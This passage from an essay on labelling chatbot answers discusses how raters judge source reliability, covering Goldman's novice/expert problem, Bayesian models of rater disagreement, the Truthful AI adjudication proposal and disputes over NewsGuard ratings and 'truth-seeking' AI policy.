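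Checking whether sources are independent could prevent some false balance. Ten pages that repeat the planted texts about the Swedish disease would count as one source. But a false claim can have several independent supporters, as many old misconceptions do, and then the model rater has to decide whether their evidence is good enough to mention. Models tend to trust impressive but impossible statistics, so the rater could accept a dispute that a specialist would dismiss.

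An overly strict rule that recognised a dispute only when official bodies disagreed might keep the chatbot from ever mentioning James. If any peer-reviewed paper could establish a dispute, though, nearly every medical answer would need a list of objections. The raters who chose "accurate" and those who chose "disputed" disagreed about how much a narrative review counts against official advice, so whoever writes the rule for the coffee question has to settle this.

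## Why is agreement on reliability hard to reach even in principle?

Anyone weighing James's review against official advice needs a reason to trust one more than the other. A good reason would be that one has been right more often. But to know that, they would have to know which of each source's past claims were true, and they probably learned most of what they know about caffeine from other sources.

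### A circular argument

The problem has four premises:

1. Raters can't check most claims themselves, so they rely on sources.
2. A rater should believe a source only with some reason to think it reliable.
3. A reliable source is one whose claims are usually true, so a rater needs to know how its past claims turned out.
4. The rater couldn't check most of those past claims either.

A rater's trust in one source may depend mostly on trust in others. A rater might trust the NHS because doctors agree with it, trust doctors because medical schools trained them, and trust medical schools because the NHS hires their graduates. A rater who keeps asking for reasons will never finish, end up back at the NHS, or stop at something they trust without a track record to support it. Two careful raters who stop at different places can disagree without either making a mistake.

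Programs that estimate sources and facts together have the same problem, which is why they need a starting value for each source's accuracy.

Some philosophers reject the second premise. Tyler Burge and Richard Foley hold that people may believe what others tell them unless they have a stronger reason not to. Goldman (2001) replies in *Experts* that this doesn't help when two experts contradict each other, because the listener is equally entitled to believe each. A rater who has opened both the NHS page and James's review faces this problem.

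### What a non-specialist can go on

Goldman asks how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree, and lists five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments each expert gives
- how many other experts agree with each one
- what other experts think of them, including their qualifications
- their interests and biases
- their track records

The first four partly answer the third premise, because a rater can use them without knowing how a source's past claims turned out, but they are all weaker than they seem.

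A novice usually can't judge the technical parts of an argument. For example, a rater may not know whether nausea explains the link between coffee and healthy pregnancies. But the rater can see whether one side answers the other's objections, and Goldman thinks answering them is some evidence of expertise. He warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are.

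A source's interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Knowing a source's interests is less useful when both sides have them, or when a whole field shares a bias that outsiders can't see.

Counting how many experts support a claim works only if the experts are at least partly independent. If a claim is 50% likely to be true and a source that is right 90% of the time supports it, the claim becomes 90% likely. Support from a second, equally accurate and independent source would raise that to about 99%, but support from a source that always copies the first would leave it at 90%. If the second source repeats all of the first one's true claims but only half of its false ones, its support raises the probability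 to about 95%. Goldman's general rule is that a second opinion adds evidence only if the second person is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

*When experts disagree* (2006) accepts that judging by how many experts hold a view is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's rule isn't true in general and that his proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. The rule seems too strict in some cases, because if many well-informed people choose to copy one source, their choice may be evidence that the source is good. This reasoning doesn't apply to a website that copies automatically.

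Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, and they are a reply to the fourth premise. Some claims that only an expert can assess today will be easy for anyone to check later. Hardly anyone in 2001 could have worked out whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to tell. Anyone can also see whether an air conditioner works after a repair. Someone who keeps getting such things right is unlikely to be guessing, especially when there are thousands of possible answers.

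If experts with good records train or recommend someone, a novice has some reason to trust that person too. So the reasoning doesn't have to be circular, because some of it starts from things people can see for themselves.

Goldman still calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed", because novices only occasionally know the records of the experts they have to choose between. A juror can't look them up, and a rater with ten minutes per comparison has little time to. Many claims also never become easy to check. One healthy baby wouldn't settle the coffee question, because nobody claims that caffeine harms every pregnancy. Even a source with an excellent record on eclipses might be careless about medicine.

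*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes two ways to choose between experts: assessing the issue yourself or assessing the experts. It considers the first extremely unpromising because novices lack the experts' training, and it argues for giving up on the problem altogether. A rater can give up on choosing between experts only if the project offers a label such as "disputed" or lets raters skip the item.

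### How two reasonable raters can drift apart

A small example shows why raters with different starting beliefs might not come to agree, even as they see more of what each source publishes.

Suppose reliable outlets are right about 90% of claims, all others are right about 50%, and outlets make mistakes independently. Each claim is equally likely to be true or false. One rater thinks outlet A has a 0.8 chance of being reliable and outlet B a 0.4 chance. A second rater thinks the reverse. Now suppose A and B contradict each other about a claim that neither rater can check.

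Two reliable outlets would contradict each other 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), compared with 50% if at least one is unreliable. The contradiction is therefore evidence that they aren't both reliable, but it doesn't show which one to doubt.

The first rater began with a 0.32 chance that both outlets are reliable (0.8 × 0.4) and a 0.48 chance that only A is (0.8 × 0.6). By Bayes' rule, this rater's new trust in A is

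(0.32 × 0.18 + 0.48 × 0.5) / (0.32 × 0.18 + 0.68 × 0.5) = 0.75

The same calculation for the second rater gives 0.25.

| Contradictions | First rater's trust in A | Second rater's trust in A | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| One | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Two | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| Very many | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.59 |

Both raters trust A less than before, but the second rater's trust falls much further, because each rater mostly blames the outlet they already doubted. Neither has made an error in reasoning. The gap stops growing near 0.59 because both raters have by then ruled out that A and B are both reliable, and they can learn nothing else from more contradictions.

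After the first contradiction, the first rater thinks A's version is 70% likely to be true and the second thinks it is 30% likely. If both have to choose between "accurate" and "inaccurate", they will give opposite labels every time A and B disagree.

If the raters saw the outlets agree once at the start, the gap between the raters would narrow from 0.40 to 0.33. If both outlets were reliable, they would agree 82% of the time, and both raters would eventually trust both. But if only one outlet were reliable, or neither were, the outlets would agree half the time in either case, and the gap would still end up near 0.59.

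Checkable claims can close the gap between raters' trust in a source. Suppose the gap has reached 0.59, and the raters then find out for themselves that A was right in one of its disputes with B. The first rater's trust in A rises to 0.86 and the second's to 0.40, which cuts the gap to 0.46. After three such disputes, if A is right in all of them, their trust is 0.96 and 0.79, and the gap is 0.17. If A is reliable and B isn't, A should be right in about nine in ten of these disputes, so the raters won't need to check many.

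An independent third outlet could also help, even if nobody could check its claims. In this example, two outlets agree 82% of the time only if both are reliable, so if A and the third outlet agreed that often, both raters would come to trust A. But a rater who suspected one outlet of copying the other could reasonably remain unconvinced.

### When raters trust their own judgement

The two raters began with quite different opinions. *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2024) shows that even a small bias can lead to a large difference in trust. In the paper's mathematical model, people never find out the truth about any issue. They judge news sources by comparing them with their own reasoning or experience, which they wrongly believe to be free of political bias.

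In the simplest version, a person's trust in a source settles at

source's accuracy + (person's bias × source's bias) / person's accuracy

Accuracy here is a correlation with the truth, and bias is a correlation with the conservative position, so a liberal bias is negative.

Suppose a slightly conservative rater has an accuracy of 0.2 and a bias of 0.1. A neutral source has an accuracy of 0.5, and a conservative source has an accuracy of 0.3 and a bias of 0.6. The rater's trust is 0.5 in the neutral source and 0.3 + (0.1 × 0.6) / 0.2, or 0.6, in the conservative one, so the rater trusts the less accurate source more. A liberal rater with the same accuracy and an equally small bias in the other direction would have no trust in the conservative source.

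People who know that their own judgement is weak don't expect even an excellent source to match it closely, so a slightly better match looks like strong evidence. Here the rater's own views correlate at 0.12 with the conservative source and 0.10 with the neutral one. If both raters had the same biases but an accuracy of 0.5, one would trust the conservative source at 0.42 and the other at 0.18, and both would prefer the neutral source.

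In the model, people who see every source can disagree less than people who each choose one, but they can also disagree just as much or more. Disagreement can increase when biases are so small that everyone would choose the neutral source if limited to one. Gentzkow and colleagues suggest that improving scientific literacy, or giving more prominence to sources that both sides already trust, may do more good than getting people to read more widely.

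They also considered people who start with nothing they trust. Such people could never tell an accurate source from a useless one, or even from one that was always wrong. This is a mathematical version of the circular argument.

The model is about political news, and the same effect has not been shown in labelling projects. It also assumes that nobody ever learns the truth, which is too pessimistic for many factual claims. But the model fits projects in which raters know little about the subject, cannot check the answer and have a vague sense of which page "sounds right".

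### Giving the decision to an institution

If raters can't agree on which sources to trust, someone else could decide for them. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) discusses institutions that would judge whether AI systems' statements are true. Certification bodies would test systems, including before release, and adjudication bodies would consider complaints about particular statements. Governments could establish these bodies by law, or companies could set them up themselves.

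The standard would be to avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. In one version, evaluators and a group of benchmark AI systems each score a statement's accuracy from 0 to 1, and the statement is negligent only if both scores fall below a threshold. This avoids punishing a company for a mistake that no current system could have caught, and the standard rises as AI improves.

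Evaluators would score each meaning of an ambiguous statement, then weight the scores by how many users are likely to understand it that way. Suppose 70% of users take "a cup or two of coffee" to mean small cups of instant, and evaluators score the claim 0.8 on that reading. The other 30% think of large mugs of filter coffee, and the claim scores 0.2 on that reading. The statement would get 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.62. This would deal with the third rater's objection about cup sizes without anyone having to choose a single meaning.

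For questions that evaluators can't settle, Evans and colleagues suggest penalising only overconfident answers. An AI system couldn't state flatly that a high minimum wage doesn't reduce employment, but it could say that this seems to be so in most places and that many people disagree. It could even say that the Earth seems flat to it, if it added that almost every scientist disagrees. Under this rule, a chatbot could take either side on coffee if it mentioned the other. Answers could fill up with caveats, though Evans and colleagues expect users to prefer systems that avoid unnecessary ones.

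They accept that the institutions would make errors, as every method of deciding what is true does, but worry that the errors could become permanent in two ways. Political interests could take control of the evaluators and use them for censorship or propaganda, or the evaluators' past decisions could become a fixed idea of the truth that nobody could challenge. As safeguards, they suggest publishing detailed reasons, treating many verdicts as provisional and not relying heavily on precedent.

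These safeguards make mistakes easier to correct, but the evaluators would still have to choose which sources to believe. Someone who distrusts the sources will distrust the verdict, however well the evaluators explain it. Evans and colleagues also wanted evaluators to understand any important topic at least as well as the AI. They saw no problem with this in 2021, when groups of human experts could outperform AI on almost all questions. This is a much bigger problem now, and even the specialists in the *DeepFact* study missed many planted errors.

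### NewsGuard and the Federal Trade Commission

Since 2025, several disputes in the United States have shown how political the choice of who judges reliability can become. In May 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer protection law, demanded records going back to 2018 from the media-rating company NewsGuard. That September, it approved a merger between the advertising companies Omnicom and Interpublic on conditions that effectively barred Omnicom from using NewsGuard. In April 2026, the advertising companies Dentsu, WPP and Publicis accepted similar terms. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that these three companies can't direct advertisers' money according to "viewpoints as to the veracity of news reporting" unless the advertisers explicitly ask for it.

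The FTC's argument is about competition. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, accused NewsGuard in 2024 of leading "collusive ad-boycotts" against conservative and independent media, and said it seemed to treat major left-leaning outlets leniently. The FTC (2026) presented its action in April 2026 as stopping collusion between the largest advertising agencies. If agencies agree to avoid an outlet, the outlet could lose money even though some of their clients would have been happy to advertise there. *FTC Blasts NewsGuard's Bid To Block Investigation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the FTC also denies retaliating against NewsGuard.

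In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), NewsGuard makes a free-speech argument against the FTC, accusing it of punishing the company for its opinions about news outlets. The company denies any political bias and points out that it scores Fox News above MSNBC, and the conservative Daily Caller above the liberal Daily Kos. It adds that two advocacy groups accused it of opposite biases within a few months.

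None of this shows whether the ratings are fair, because one of the two groups could be right and NewsGuard chose which pairs of outlets to mention. The courts may not settle the question either, because NewsGuard argues that the FTC's actions would be unconstitutional even if the ratings were biased. In an earlier case, a federal court dismissed a lawsuit by Consortium News, a left-leaning site with low scores, on the grounds that the ratings were protected editorial opinion. That ruling helps NewsGuard defend its right to publish the scores, but it doesn't assure a labelling project that they are accurate.

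The FTC dropped its demand for records in April 2026, saying the settlement with the agencies had made the demand unnecessary. A judge then refused to block the FTC's actions for the time being because NewsGuard hadn't shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed, and in October an appeals court asked its lawyer what harm it had suffered, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. The restrictions apply to advertising agencies, so AI companies can still use the ratings.

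### Wikipedia's list and "truth-seeking" AI

Wikipedia's list of sources has drawn similar complaints. Larry Sanger, who co-founded the encyclopedia, called in 2025 for an end to what he considers source blacklists. Senator Ted Cruz complained to the Wikimedia Foundation that October that editors rate CNN and MSNBC as reliable but not Fox News's political coverage. The case for the list is that it saves editors from repeating the same arguments, and that they can reopen a discussion when they have new evidence. But editors learn about an outlet's mistakes largely from other outlets they consider reliable, so critics who distrust those outlets have little reason to accept the ratings.

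The federal government has also set a standard for AI. Under a July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, agencies should buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. A truth-seeking model has to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where "reliable information" is incomplete or contradictory. This is a sensible description of a good answer about coffee, but someone still has to decide which information is reliable.

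In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy that would apply to AI companies more widely. The FTC argues that consumers expect AI systems to be objective and accurate, so a company that distorts answers for undisclosed ideological reasons could be deceiving them. The law firm BCLP's analysis, *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE* (2026), quotes the FTC's example of a company that secretly trains a model to correct "historical injustices in the facts". BCLP notes that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical. Another law firm, Reed Smith (2026), says a company could pursue other goals if it disclosed them clearly and repeatedly.

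Critics object for different reasons. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, argues that the FTC hasn't explained how the First Amendment would allow this use of its powers. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, rejects the suggestion that a company could deceive people by complying with state AI laws. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, shares the FTC's concern that some state laws threaten free speech, but urges it to show restraint and consider how its own actions would affect expression.

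One advantage of requiring disclosure is that people can agree a company should be open about its aims without agreeing on which sources are reliable. Disclosure is less helpful when the company thinks its only aim is accuracy. Suppose a company trained its chatbot to prefer outlets with high NewsGuard scores. The company might see this as a way to reduce errors, while a regulator who thought the scores were biased might see it as hidden ideological steering. To resolve this, they would still have to agree on whether NewsGuard is right.

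### Where agreement is possible

The coffee sentence contains at least three questions, and raters have very different chances of agreeing on them.

People who distrust each other's sources can still settle some factual questions, such as how much caffeine two cups of coffee contain. They could agree on a cup size and a brewing method, then send samples to a laboratory they both accept. A source that often got such figures wrong would soon have a poor record. Dates, quotations, election results and weather forecasts are similar, because people can check them directly or wait for the outcome.

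Two raters who trust the same sources might still disagree about whether 200 mg of caffeine a day harms a fetus, because the evidence itself is thin. They could more easily agree that the question is open, and on what kind of study would change their minds.

Political pressure can make a question look open when it isn't. Evans and colleagues contrast the minimum wage, where powerful interests are involved and the evidence really is ambiguous, with evolution and intelligent design, where only evolution is true. A project that labelled every heated public argument "disputed" would wrongly apply that label to evolution.

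How much risk counts as "safe" depends partly on values, and so does the choice between two sources that make different kinds of mistakes. Suppose two health websites each assess 100 products, of which 10 are dangerous.

| | Cautious site | Relaxed site |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous products it calls safe | 0 | 6 |
| Safe products it calls dangerous | 18 | 0 |
| Correct verdicts | 82% | 94% |
| Total cost if a missed danger is as bad as one false alarm | 18 | 6 |
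| Total cost if a missed danger is as bad as five false alarms | 18 | 30 |

The relaxed site is right more often, so it is more reliable if every error counts equally. Anyone who thinks a missed danger is more than three times as bad as a false alarm should prefer the cautious site. A pregnant woman who could easily give up coffee might choose the cautious site, while a doctor worried about frightening patients needlessly might choose the relaxed one.

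More fact-checking wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because both people could accept every number in the table and still disagree. A project could publish each site's two error rates separately and let users weigh them. A project that needs a single score has to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed danger, and it should state the number it chose.
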